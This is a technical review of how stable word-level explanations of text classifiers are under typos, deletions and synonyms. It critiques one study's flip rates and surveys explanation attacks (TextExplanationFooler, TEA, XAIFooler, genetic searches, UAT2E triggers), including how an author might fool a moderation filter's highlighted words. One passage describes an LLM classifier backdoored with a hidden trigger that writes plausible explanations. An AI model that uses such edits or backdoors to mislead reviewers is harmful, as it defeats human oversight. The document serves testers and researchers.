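The encoders were BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, with 110 and 125 million parameters. The decoders were two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Each model classified 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (short snippets from film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and IMDB (whole film reviews). Every text had 18 edited versions, which makes 64,800 cases across the six models. Zhang and colleagues ranked each text's words by leave-one-out scores before and after each edit and counted how often the top word changed.

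| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The encoders average 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, which is 73% lower. The gap is narrowest on SST-2, where the decoders are 61% lower in the table (68% in the paper's text). Llama 70B's rate is 44% below the average for the two smallest decoders. But doubling the size of Qwen made almost no difference on SST-2 or IMDB, and nearly all of its gain came from AG News.

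The rates differ even more by kind of edit.

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Reordering nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Typos (swapped or deleted letters) | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

For typos, Zhang and colleagues report only that the decoders' rates were 72 to 74% lower. The figures in the typo row are estimates, calculated by subtracting the figures for the other edits from the overall averages. Those averages don't represent a real inbox, because they weight six kinds of edit equally, although customers make some much more often than others.

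The rates in both tables cover all cases, including those where the edit changed the label. The explanation ought to change in those cases, so a fairer comparison would use only the cases where the label stayed the same. This would not affect RoBERTa's rate, because its label never changed. The decoders' rates could rise, but not enough to close the gap. Llama 8B had the highest average among the decoders, 0.150. Even if the edits had changed half of its labels and every flip had occurred in the other half, the rate in that half would be only 0.30, against 0.465 for RoBERTa.

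### Size, training and a label that never changed

The decoders' advantage could be due to their size, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to architecture because Qwen 7B and Llama 8B had almost the same flip rate, but that shows only that two decoders of similar size behave alike. To separate size from architecture, they would have needed to test a small decoder or a large encoder.

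Research on how noise affects models' performance gives another reason for doubt. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared sentence encoders and decoder LLMs, and found that missing words degraded models with very different architectures at nearly the same rate. The effect of typos differed between models, depending mainly on their training objective. Eight encoders that had reacted very differently to noise behaved alike after brief further training with a common objective. Performance and explanations can respond differently to noise, but Zhang and colleagues found their largest relative gap on word deletion, where Tao and colleagues found little difference between architectures.

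The other objections are inferences from the study's published formulas and figures. The most serious is that RoBERTa kept its label in all 10,800 cases, even when the edit removed a fifth of the words, as would a classifier that gives every text the same label. Zhang and colleagues report neither fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) nor accuracy for the encoders. The standard downloads of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have no trained classifier head, and the usual software adds one with random weights. Without fine-tuning, the probabilities would hardly depend on the text, the word ranked most important would be close to arbitrary, and almost any edit could change it.

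Working encoders do change their labels when the text is edited. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2, with 94% accuracy. Misspelling an average of 1.8 words per sentence changed 4.3% of its labels, and replacing an average of 1.6 words with synonyms changed 9.0%. They chose these edits to disturb the explanation, so random edits should change fewer labels, but are unlikely to change none in 10,800 cases. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced random letters with neighbouring keys. BERT's F1 score on SST-2, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with 5% of characters wrong and to 0.54 with 20%, even though they had fine-tuned it on equally noisy text.

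If the encoders in the Workday study were not fine-tuned, the study compares classifiers that work with ones that don't. Publishing the encoders' accuracy on the unedited texts would show whether this is the case.

### Word positions and tied scores

Under the published formula, deleting any word before the top word counts as a flip, and one can work out how much this matters. Suppose a text has n words, the top word is equally likely to be anywhere, and an edit deletes d words at random. The top word keeps its position only if every deletion falls after it, which has probability

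(n − d) / [n(d + 1)].

For a 230-word film review at 5% severity, d is 11 and the probability is 0.08, so the flip rate would be 0.92 even if the explanation still highlighted the same word whenever that word survived. This artefact alone gives an average flip rate of 0.7 to 0.8 across the three severities and texts of about 20, 40 and 230 words, roughly the lengths in the three datasets. The encoders' rate of 0.834 is not much higher.

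The decoders' rate of 0.198 is too low to fit the same assumptions, under which film reviews, a third of the cases, would by themselves push the average above 0.3. Comparing the words' spelling would not explain the low rate either, because every typo in the top word would then count as a flip. Deleting letters at the three severities hits a five-letter word about 44% of the time, far more often than the decoders' typo rate of about 0.15. The likely explanations are that the program tracked the words by some method that the formula leaves out, or that the decoders' top word was usually at the very start of the text.

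Tied scores could make the first word the top word. When several words tie for the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Suppose a decoder gives the shop message a probability of 1.00 for "complaint", and still gives 1.00 when any single word is removed. Every score is then zero, and "refund" is the top word only because it comes first in the message. The first position stays on top after a typo, deletion or reordering, so the flip rate is zero even though the explanation contains no information.

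Exact ties can easily occur with LLMs. Zhang and colleagues ran the decoders through a program called Ollama, which returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. A label outside those 20 therefore has no probability to compare. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, handles this by setting the chosen label's probability to exactly 1.0 when the opposite label is missing from the top 20. If Zhang and colleagues did something similar, confident answers would often produce ties.

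Overconfidence would make ties more common. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions judge their own confidence less accurately than the base models they come from. This is only indirect support, because the study asked models to state their confidence instead of reading it from token probabilities. If larger models are more certain of their labels, ties could also explain part of the improvement with size.

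A tester can check for this by counting the texts whose highest score is tied and recomputing the flip rate without them. Those texts need a separate report anyway, because an interface that highlights one word will do so even when no single word scores highest.

Reordering moves at most a fifth of the words, so shifted positions should account for only about 0.12 of the encoders' rate of 0.692. The rest could be a real effect, or the result of an untrained classifier. Explainers can also be biased towards certain positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods on natural text and on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, where no token should score higher than another. Some methods still systematically favoured certain positions, mostly towards the end of the input in the older of its two BERT-type models. With such a method, moving a word can change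 its score even if the classifier treats it the same way.

### Why a typo can do more than a synonym

Typos are likely to change explanations more than synonyms do, because BERT splits any word outside its vocabulary into pieces that are in it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, "nature" is a single token, but the misspelling "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and the first piece has a meaning of its own. A common synonym is usually a single token in the vocabulary. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does.

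Even so, the encoders' flip rate of about 0.03 for synonyms and back-translation is suspiciously low. At 20% severity, a 230-word review should have about 46 words replaced. The replacements come from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations that doesn't account for context. Atmakuri and colleagues gave up on WordNet for their synonym test after it turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". It would be surprising if dozens of such replacements left the top word unchanged in 97% of cases while typos changed it in about 60%.

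The low flip rates under back-translation are even stranger. Translating a long review into German and back will nearly always add or remove a word before the middle, which shifts the positions of the words after it. A comparison by position should therefore report a flip for most reviews unless the top word is near the start, and the encoders' high flip rate under deletion suggests that it usually is not. A plausible explanation is that many texts came back unchanged or nearly so. Counting the words each edit changed would show whether this happened. Until that is known, the low rates are poor evidence that explanations survive paraphrase.

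*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that synonyms are harmless. It had an LLM mark students' answers before and after edits. Synonyms reduced the reliability of the marks more than typos or scanning errors did, while paraphrases had a negligible or slightly positive effect. In some failures, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. The study measured marks and not explanations, but it shows that a badly chosen synonym can affect a decoder's output.

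### Two smaller studies of encoders

Atmakuri and colleagues seem at first to contradict the Workday study on deletion. They explained their fine-tuned RoBERTa with integrated gradients and counted an explanation as markedly changed if its cosine similarity to the original fell below a threshold. (Cosine similarity compares two lists of scores and is 1 when they are proportional.) Deleting one word from each sentence markedly changed the explanation in only 7% of sentences, and deleting two words did so in 65 of 755, or about 9%.

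But Atmakuri and colleagues deleted the words with the lowest attribution, whereas Zhang and colleagues deleted up to a fifth of the text at random. Removing a word with low attribution should barely change the other scores. For misspellings, Atmakuri and colleagues altered the word with the highest attribution. The explanation then changed markedly in 86% of sentences, and most similarities were around 0.4. The difference between 7% and 86% therefore reflects which word they edited as well as how they edited it. They also stopped at different points in the two tests, since a search for the worst deletions raised the 7% to 32%.

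Part of the 86% may come from how Atmakuri and colleagues combined scores. For deletion, they describe averaging the scores of a word's pieces. If they did the same for misspellings, a word that scored 0.6 would drop to 0.2 when it split into three pieces of 0.2 each, even though its total influence had not changed. Still, the result fits what is known about tokens and comes from a classifier that demonstrably works. It is the best evidence that a typo in an important word can shift an encoder's explanation.

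In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller effect. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, explained its labels with SHAP, and gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym, which they call paraphrasing. Their stability score fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 on the test texts. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.021) but looks small enough to be reassuring.

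However, Sakib and colleagues calculate the score by taking pairs of different texts with the same label, computing the cosine similarity of their SHAP scores, and averaging over the pairs. They do this once for the original texts and once for the edited ones, so the score does not compare a text with its own paraphrase. The two averages could be identical even if the edit had changed the top word in every text.

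The method, as described, compares the scores position by position, which also explains why the score is so low before any edit. Here are invented scores for two favourable reviews, "great film" and "a long but great film".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | great 0.5 | film 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Second review | a 0.0 | long −0.1 | but 0.0 | great 0.5 | film 0.1 |

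Both explanations assign nearly all the importance to "great", but their cosine similarity is about −0.04 because the word appears in different positions. We can therefore infer little from a score of 0.1097 about whether BERT uses the same evidence for similar texts.

Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrase than BERT's and RoBERTa's. On SST-2, DistilBERT's score fell the least in absolute terms, from 0.0061 to 0.0047, but this was the largest proportional drop, at 23% compared with 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa. Sakib and colleagues also gave SHAP only 100 evaluations per text and report no repeated runs on unedited texts, so it is unclear how much of the score is sampling noise. It would have been more informative to compare each text's explanation with that of its own paraphrase and with a second run on the original.

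### Other recent evidence

Most recent work on typos measures whether the output stays correct, and for LLMs the results are fairly encouraging. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on several tasks, including a text classification task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, Qwen's performance hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%, and OLMo lost less than ten percentage points even at 70%. Performance on mathematical reasoning fell far more. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated.

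Decoder models are not always robust to typos, however. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. The decoders BLOOM and Falcon were more vulnerable to them than mT5, an encoder-decoder model, especially at finding names in a text. The study suggests that a model's training data, size and task affect its robustness, as well as its architecture.

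A correct label doesn't imply a stable explanation, so these results make the decoders' low flip rates under typos more plausible but don't confirm them. Studies that measure explanations suggest that the choice of explainer matters too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) added noise to word embeddings and changed sentences between active and passive voice, using one LLM, Phi-3 medium. Its attribution method was more stable than the alternatives on both tests. Although the task was answering questions about stories, such differences between explainers on one model mean that a flip rate measured with leave-one-out scores may not hold for LIME or integrated gradients.

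Leave-one-out has a particular difficulty with damaged text. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, argue that randomly dropping words creates unrealistic texts, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the model. After a 20% deletion, leave-one-out removes one more word at a time from a text that is already broken, so some of the change in its scores may reflect how the classifier handles gibberish.

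Explanations based on broader concepts may be more stable than those based on single words. When *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) misspelled or replaced 5% of the words in 100 texts, the ranking of concepts stayed close to the original. That is a mild test, equivalent to changing one word in a twenty-word sentence, and the model's developers had built it to explain itself.

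Numbers from different studies are hard to compare, even when the studies use the same name for an edit, because each team writes its own code for making typos or choosing synonyms. *perturber* (2026) is meant to fix this with a shared catalogue of 68 precisely defined edits.

### Which edits matter for which models

Typos in important words are the clearest danger for encoders. The evidence includes results from a fine-tuned classifier, and the mechanism is well understood, but the 86% figure comes from one dataset and one explainer. How often a random typo has the same effect is much less certain, because the estimate of about 0.6 comes from encoders that may not have been trained for the task.

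Deleting one unimportant word usually changes an encoder's explanation very little. The rate of 0.834 for random deletion is not a reliable estimate of how often the highlighted word changes, because shifted positions could produce most of it. Reordering may be a real problem for encoders, but the only evidence is the Workday study.

Decoders probably cope better with typos than small encoders do. Their labels mostly stay the same in classification, and the measured gap in flip rates is large. The size of the advantage will remain unknown until someone repeats the comparison with fine-tuned encoders and without tied scores. There is very little evidence that the decoder architecture causes it.

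The evidence on synonyms and paraphrases does not justify confidence in either kind of model. Anyone who expects users to reword their messages should test real paraphrases and check that each one differs from the original.

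## Searching for the edit that changes the explanation most

Testing with random edits measures how stable an explanation is in ordinary use. Someone who wants to mislead a reviewer will choose an edit deliberately. A tester can imitate this with a program that tries many edits and keeps the one that changes the explanation most, which researchers call an explanation attack. Since 2021, they have found damaging edits for every text encoder and explainer they attacked, although some of those edits also changed the text's meaning.

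### The optimisation problem

Write s for the original text, s̃ for an edited version, F for the classifier's label and A for the word scores. The program looks for

s* = arg max d(A(s̃), A(s)),

subject to F(s̃) = F(s), sim(s̃, s) ≥ δ, and at most εn of the n words replaced.

Here d is the distance between two explanations, sim is the similarity in meaning between two texts, and the tester sets the limits δ and ε. The conditions exclude edits that change the label or the meaning, because such edits should change the explanation. The cap on replacements keeps small shifts in meaning from adding up to a large one.

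Replacing exactly four words in a 45-word news item, with 15 candidates for each word, gives about 7.5 billion possible edited versions. Most published searches are therefore greedy, meaning they choose one replacement at a time and never revisit earlier choices.

A different attack reverses the first two goals, changing the label while keeping the explanation the same. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues did this in *AdvChar* by replacing about two letters per text with look-alikes. Wang and Jia (2026) note in *EnsembleSHAP* that theoretical work on robust attributions mostly covers attacks that keep the label.

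An explanation can change a lot while the prediction hardly moves, because the prediction depends on the model's output and a gradient-based explanation depends on the slope of that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the effect for networks whose output consists of straight segments. The gradient is constant on each segment and jumps where two segments meet. If the output rises with slope 0.9 up to x = 1 and with slope 0.1 after that, moving from x = 0.99 to x = 1.01 raises the output by only 0.01 but cuts the gradient to a ninth of its value. This is only a rough guide to text, because BERT-type models have smoother curves and replacing a word is a much bigger step than 0.02.

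### Replacing one word at a time

TextExplanationFooler, which Ivankay and colleagues published in 2022, first blanks out each word in turn, recomputes the explanation, and ranks the words by how much the explanation changed. It then goes down this ranking and tries up to 15 synonyms for each word, subject to the part-of-speech and same-label filters, until it reaches the cap on replacements. It keeps a synonym only if the resulting explanation is further from the original than any found so far.

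Suppose the tester allows two replacements in the shop message "Refund my order, it was late and your support was rude", and blanking out "rude" changes the explanation most, followed by "refund". Part of the second step might go as follows, using invented distances where 0 means perfectly correlated scores and 1 means exactly opposite ones.

| Word | Candidate | Label | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
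| rude | impolite | complaint | 0.08 | Kept for now |
| rude | crude | complaint | 0.26 | Replaces "impolite" |
| rude | cheeky | praise | – | Rejected, label changed |
| refund | repay | complaint | 0.24 | Rejected, no improvement |
| refund | reimburse | complaint | 0.34 | Kept |

The result is "Reimburse my order, it was late and your support was crude", and the correlation between the old and new scores is 0.32. The search selected "crude" over "impolite", the better synonym, because "crude" changed the explanation more.

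Ivankay and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets: news items, short and long film reviews, Yelp reviews, and fake news articles averaging 919 words. They trained three older networks (one convolutional and two recurrent) and the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as classifiers. The explainers were integrated gradients, attention weights, and saliency maps, which score each word by the size of its gradient. With up to 40% of the words replaced, the chosen edits lowered the correlation further than random synonyms did for every dataset, classifier and explainer.

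The news item with a correlation of −0.07 had only three replacements: "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The last two were harmless, so it would be useful to know how much of the drop remains with only those two.

No classifier was clearly more stable than the others under saliency maps or integrated gradients. Attention weights were more stable in the encoders than in the older recurrent network. BERT has 144 sets of attention weights, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Ivankay and colleagues attacked each set separately with a cap of 20%. Weights in later layers changed more than those in earlier layers, while sets within a layer were about equally stable. They did not explain this pattern, but a plausible reason is that by the later layers each word's representation already contains information from the rest of the text, so replacing one word affects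 all the representations. Anyone who displays attention from the last layer because it is closest to the decision may be displaying the least stable weights.

The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace. When Ivankay and colleagues shuffled the word ranking but still picked the best synonym, the attack became only slightly weaker. Keeping the ranking but picking synonyms at random made the attack only slightly stronger than a fully random one. A tester with limited resources should therefore use them to try more synonyms.

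### Attacking a system one cannot query

Ivankay and colleagues call their attack black-box because it uses only the classifier's outputs and the finished explanations. But all three explainers need access to the inside of the model to produce those explanations, and the attack needs a new one for every candidate it tries. A moderation filter normally shows its scores and highlighted words only to the reviewer, not to the person whose post it flagged.

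Such an author could attack a model of her own and hope that the edits also work on the filter. Ivankay and colleagues tested this by measuring how edits found for one classifier and explainer affected others. The transferred edits did more damage than random ones. In the best cases, the correlation was about 0.4 lower with roughly 10% of the words replaced. The transferred edits were still clearly weaker than edits made for the target itself.

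An attack needs less computation if it uses a list of replacements prepared in advance. Ivankay and colleagues split their test texts in half, attacked the first half, and recorded the most common replacement for each word, such as "avowed" for "said", "decent" for "good" and "tar" for "oil". They then applied the list to the second half, starting with the most frequent entries, without querying any model. This changed the explanations more than random edits did, but less than the full attack did.

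The evidence that this works on an unknown system is weaker than it appears, because Ivankay and colleagues combined edits from all the classifiers and explainers in the study, then tested the lists on classifiers from the same group. A stricter test would leave the target out when building the list. An attacker who makes no queries also can't check that the label is unchanged, and nobody checks whether a word such as "tar" makes sense in a story about oil prices. Still, the approach requires almost no resources. A company that publishes the name of the open model behind its filter makes both approaches easier.

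### Fluent replacements

TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), the successor to TextExplanationFooler, uses the same two steps but gets its 15 candidates for each word from a language model, DistilBERT. To save time, Ivankay and colleagues hide several words at once. When replacing 15 words in a 100-word text, hiding five at a time takes three queries to the language model instead of 15. This made TEA nearly as fast as the older attack, whereas using a full-size BERT without this shortcut took roughly twice as long.

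They scored each edit by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text, and called this ratio the robustness constant. They measured the change in the text with two sentence encoders and, separately, by the rise in perplexity. For most combinations of classifier and explainer, TEA's constants over the whole range of caps were higher than the older attack's, by 30 to 50% with the sentence encoders and by 50 to 150% with perplexity.

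One of their examples shows where such gains can come from. A news item reports that Intel is preparing "new wi-fi chips".

| | Older attack | TEA |
|---|---|---|
| "new wi-fi chips" becomes | "nouveau wi-fi chips" | "wireless wi-fi chips" |
| "introduce a chip" becomes | "insert a dies" | "launch a specification" |
| Correlation of explanations | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Similarity of texts | 0.91 | 0.98 |
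| Robustness constant | 4 | 20 |

The two edits changed the explanation by almost the same amount. The constant is five times as high for TEA because the sentence encoder placed its text closer to the original. But TEA's text states different facts, since "specification" and "chip" are not synonyms, and neither are "wireless" and "new". Because it is still a readable sentence, it is more dangerous than the older attack's obvious gibberish if a person is supposed to catch bad edits by skimming.

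Ivankay and colleagues aim to find the highest robustness constant, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the text. But their published algorithm keeps whichever candidate changes the explanation most, however much it changes the text. If TEA's code does the same, a search that maximised the ratio directly might find higher constants than those reported.

### Sparing the important words

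Replacing the word that mattered most necessarily changes the explanation. Burger and colleagues therefore designed XAIFooler, their 2023 attack on LIME, to leave the top-ranked words alone. It protects the top five words in film reviews, the top three in symptom descriptions and the top two in tweets. It keeps a replacement for any other word if the change lowers the rank-biased overlap between the original explanation and the new one.

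One patient described a rash that gets worse in winter and needs regular moisturising, and also mentioned joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh in the explanation without changing the predicted disease. Both replacements are good synonyms and unrelated to joints, so a doctor reading the new explanation would have no reason to suspect that the wording had affected it.

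The table gives the results for film reviews. "Re-run" is a second explanation of the unedited text, and rank movement is the absolute change in the ranks of the original top five words.

| Classifier | Movement: re-run | Random edits | XAIFooler | Top five kept: re-run | Random edits | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 4.92 | 5.90 | 10.43 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| BERT | 5.66 | 6.80 | 11.44 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
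| RoBERTa | 5.90 | 7.33 | 12.65 | 82% | 78% | 72% |

Burger and colleagues do not state whether the movement is a total for the five words or an average per word. Under attack on DistilBERT, each word moved about two places if the figure is a total, or about ten if it is an average. A total is more plausible, because an average would mean that merely re-running LIME dropped each displaced word by some 15 places or more.

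The last three columns matter more for a reader who sees only the top five words. Across five film reviews, re-running LIME on DistilBERT replaced about four of the 25 highlighted words, and the attack replaced about six. Two extra words is a modest effect for a deliberate attack, and some of it may be chance, since the search keeps whichever LIME result looks worst. Random edits replaced no more words than the re-run. The attack had a larger effect on how the words were ranked. The average rank correlation among the top five, with negative values counted as zero, fell from 0.66 on a re-run to 0.35 under attack. Most of this damage would not show in an interface that lists five words without ranking them, but it would in one that highlights a single word.

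Burger and colleagues also tried the attack on 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. In one, the writer criticizes liberals for "thinking it's ok to dictate" where Israeli Jews may live, and later uses the word "think". XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", which moved "thinking" from fifth place to first in the explanation, ahead of "liberals". A moderator would then see an innocuous word as the main reason for the label. LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together, so the edit probably gave "thinking" more influence by merging two words into one feature. An attacker could do the same by repeating any harmless word, and a tester can detect this by checking whether a replacement already occurs elsewhere in the text.

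Choosing which word to edit mattered more for XAIFooler than for TextExplanationFooler. Averaged over all datasets and classifiers, the rank movement was 3.51 when both the word and its replacement were random, 4.63 when only the replacement was chosen, and 6.11 when both were chosen. XAIFooler's small cap on edits may explain the difference, because Ivankay and colleagues found that the ranking of words matters less as more edits are permitted.

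### Other targets for the search

The first of these attacks on text, which Sinha and colleagues published in 2021, ranks words by leave-one-out importance and tries up to 50 neighbours for each. It has two versions with different definitions of distance. One is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. The other compares their location of mass,

LOM = Σ t·iₜ / Σ iₜ,

where iₜ is the score of the word at position t. If the important words are near the start of the text, the location of mass is low, and if they are near the end, it is high. An explanation can change completely without moving this centre, for instance when the importance moves from the middle word to the first and last words equally. Negative scores can also bring the denominator close to zero, and the location then jumps for no good reason. In tests by Burger and colleagues, a search based on it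 moved the centre by half the length of the text after very few edits, and often left the ranking of words much as it was.

The straight-line distance worked better. The table gives the average rank correlation for integrated gradients with up to 10% of the words replaced. Lower values mean a stronger attack. The edits labelled "Chosen" were selected to maximise the straight-line distance.

| Classifier | SST-2: chosen | SST-2: random | AG News: chosen | AG News: random |
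|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Adversarial training means further training on edited texts that had fooled the classifier into changing its label. The BERT trained this way had the least stable explanations in the table, so a classifier that keeps its label under attack can still have fragile explanations. Sinha and colleagues did not test an ordinary BERT, so it is unclear whether the training made the explanations worse or BERT's were worse to begin with.

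The same-label condition still allows large changes in the classifier's confidence. In one example, three replacements turned "A sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier called both negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, and a faithful explanation should reflect that drop. The first replacement alone, "tedious" to "exasperating", caused most of the shift in the location of mass while leaving the confidence at 0.97, so it is better evidence that the explanation is unstable. A tester can address this by also limiting how far the label's probability may move, say to 0.05.

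### From encoders to LLM classifiers

The encoders in these studies date from 2018 and 2019. The results still matter to companies that use such models, but for LLM classifiers they are only of historical interest. No one appears to have published a search for edits that keep a current LLM classifier's label but change its word scores, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of search to the confidence an LLM states in words. The attack deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much the stated confidence changes, and then replaces the most influential ones with synonyms or misspells them. Measuring the distance between explanations instead of the change in stated confidence would turn this into an explanation attack.

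*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The attack keeps the model's predictions but moves the highlighted region of an image to a place the attacker chooses. This is a stronger result than most of those on text, where attackers search only for an edit that makes the explanation different. An author who wants a moderator to see one particular harmless word highlighted needs a targeted attack.

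In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), the attacker alters the model instead of searching for an edit. They train an LLM classifier so that a hidden trigger in the text decides the label, while the model writes an explanation that appears to be based on the text. On news topics, 46 to 63% of the attacks still succeeded against a detector set to wrongly flag 10% of clean texts. This shows that a sensible explanation can accompany a label with a quite different cause, but not whether an ordinary LLM's explanations hold up when a sentence is reworded.

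The amount of computation doesn't explain the gap in the research. For a 45-word news item, with leave-one-out scores and four replacements with 15 candidates each, the search needs about 106 explanations (one for the original, 45 for the ranking and 60 for the candidates). Each explanation takes 46 queries, so the total is about 4,900 short queries. With LIME at its default of 5,000 copies, the same search would take 530,000, so leave-one-out is the practical choice for a first test. Tied scores are a more serious obstacle. If an overconfident LLM gives every word a score of zero, the search has no score differences to guide it. It would end without finding an edit, and a careless tester could report the explanation as stable.

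### When a search finds nothing

A successful search proves that one permitted edit changes one explanation by at least the measured amount, provided that the edit preserves the meaning and the change exceeds re-run variation. No later finding can overturn that result. However, it does not show how often customers would make the edit by accident, or whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault.

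A failed search proves much less, as Burger and Walter found when they gave two programs the same task. One used the usual greedy search, and the other used a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten edited versions of a text at once. In each of up to ten rounds, it discards the weaker half, combines pairs of survivors by joining the start of one to the end of the other, and makes further replacements. It can therefore reach combinations that a greedy search rules out early. In the shop message, "impolite" and "repay" together might move the explanation by 0.45, but the greedy search never tries that pair because it has already chosen "crude" over "impolite".

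On tweets, with a strict threshold of 30% similarity and a weighted version of Spearman's footrule, the greedy search found no successful edits, while the genetic algorithm found one for 24% of the texts. Using the greedy search alone would have made LIME look perfectly stable in that setting. The samples were small, however, and the published percentages fit counts of 0 out of 20 and 4 out of 17. The results on symptom descriptions are more convincing. Across three versions of rank-biased overlap and four thresholds, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. In the strictest setting for the version with p = 0.5, it succeeded on 45% of texts, compared with 9% for the greedy search.

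Under the plain Jaccard index, the greedy search did as well as or better than the genetic algorithm at every threshold, but some of its successes were false because the edit changed the meaning of the text. For a patient with a rash on the "back, elbows, and knees", it changed "knees" to "hips", which changes the location of the rash. In the same text, the genetic algorithm changed "covered" to "encompassed", which is clumsy but accurate. In a tweet about a word game, the greedy search made the better edit, changing "good job" to "nice job", while the genetic algorithm changed "hit" to "strike".

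Time limits make failed searches even harder to interpret. XAIFooler took three to seven minutes on an average tweet, and the genetic algorithm took about 250% longer than the greedy search. When Burger and colleagues compared similarity measures in 2025, they left out film reviews because the runs would have taken about 125 days on a graphics card. Long texts have therefore been searched least thoroughly, even though they offer the most possible edits.

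A tester who finds no edit that changes the explanation should report which words the program could change, how many candidates it tried, and how many explanations it computed. She can better estimate how often explanations can be changed by running a second kind of search on the same texts and counting a success by either one. For very short texts, she can try every edit. With five content words, 15 synonyms each and at most two replacements, the shop message has 2,325 edited versions, and computing leave-one-out scores for all of them takes about 28,000 queries. If none of these versions changes the top word, the explanation is stable against up to two replacements from that list of synonyms, but a typo or a synonym outside the list could still change it.

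## Rationales and explanations written by the model

LIME and similar programs explain a classifier from the outside. Some systems produce their own explanations, either by selecting a passage and classifying from it alone or by writing out reasons. Edits to the input text can change these explanations too, but written reasons are much harder to compare than lists of scores.

### Models that classify from a selected passage

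These models have a selector, which marks words or sentences in the text, and a predictor, which chooses the label from the marked text alone. Training rewards correct labels and usually limits how much the selector may mark. If the predictor receives only "late and your support was rude", the word "refund" can't have influenced it, so the marked passage seems faithful by design.

But the selector has read the whole text, so its choice of words can signal the label to the predictor. If it marked a comma in every complaint and a full stop in every favourable message, the predictor could label texts from punctuation. A similar problem, called degeneration, occurs in practice when the predictor adapts to the poor selections it receives early in training and the selector comes to select meaningless tokens.

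*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested whether attacks could change the predictions of rationalization models. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), by Zhang, Kong and colleagues, tried to change which passages the models select as explanations. Its method, UAT2E, searches for one set of trigger words that works on a whole dataset. It inserts 25 tokens, in five groups of five, between the sentences of each text. For each token, it uses the model's gradients to find 15 candidate replacements and keeps the one that most changes the selection without changing the prediction. One version steers the selector away from the words it originally chose, and the other steers it towards the triggers.

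The 200 tests used film, beer and hotel reviews, fact-checking (FEVER) and reading comprehension (MultiRC). They covered five models (RNP, VIB, SPECTRA, FR and DR), each with two encoders, two kinds of training and both versions of the attack. The table shows SPECTRA's results on beer reviews next to those for hand-written sentences from the 2022 study.

| | UAT2E triggers | Hand-written sentences |
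|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Overlap with the passage people marked | 38.6% → 26.9% | 38.3% → 37.0% |
| Inserted tokens that the model selected | 51% | 15% |
| Originally selected tokens that it kept | 58% | 83% |
| The same, counting only tokens people had marked | 83% | 91% |

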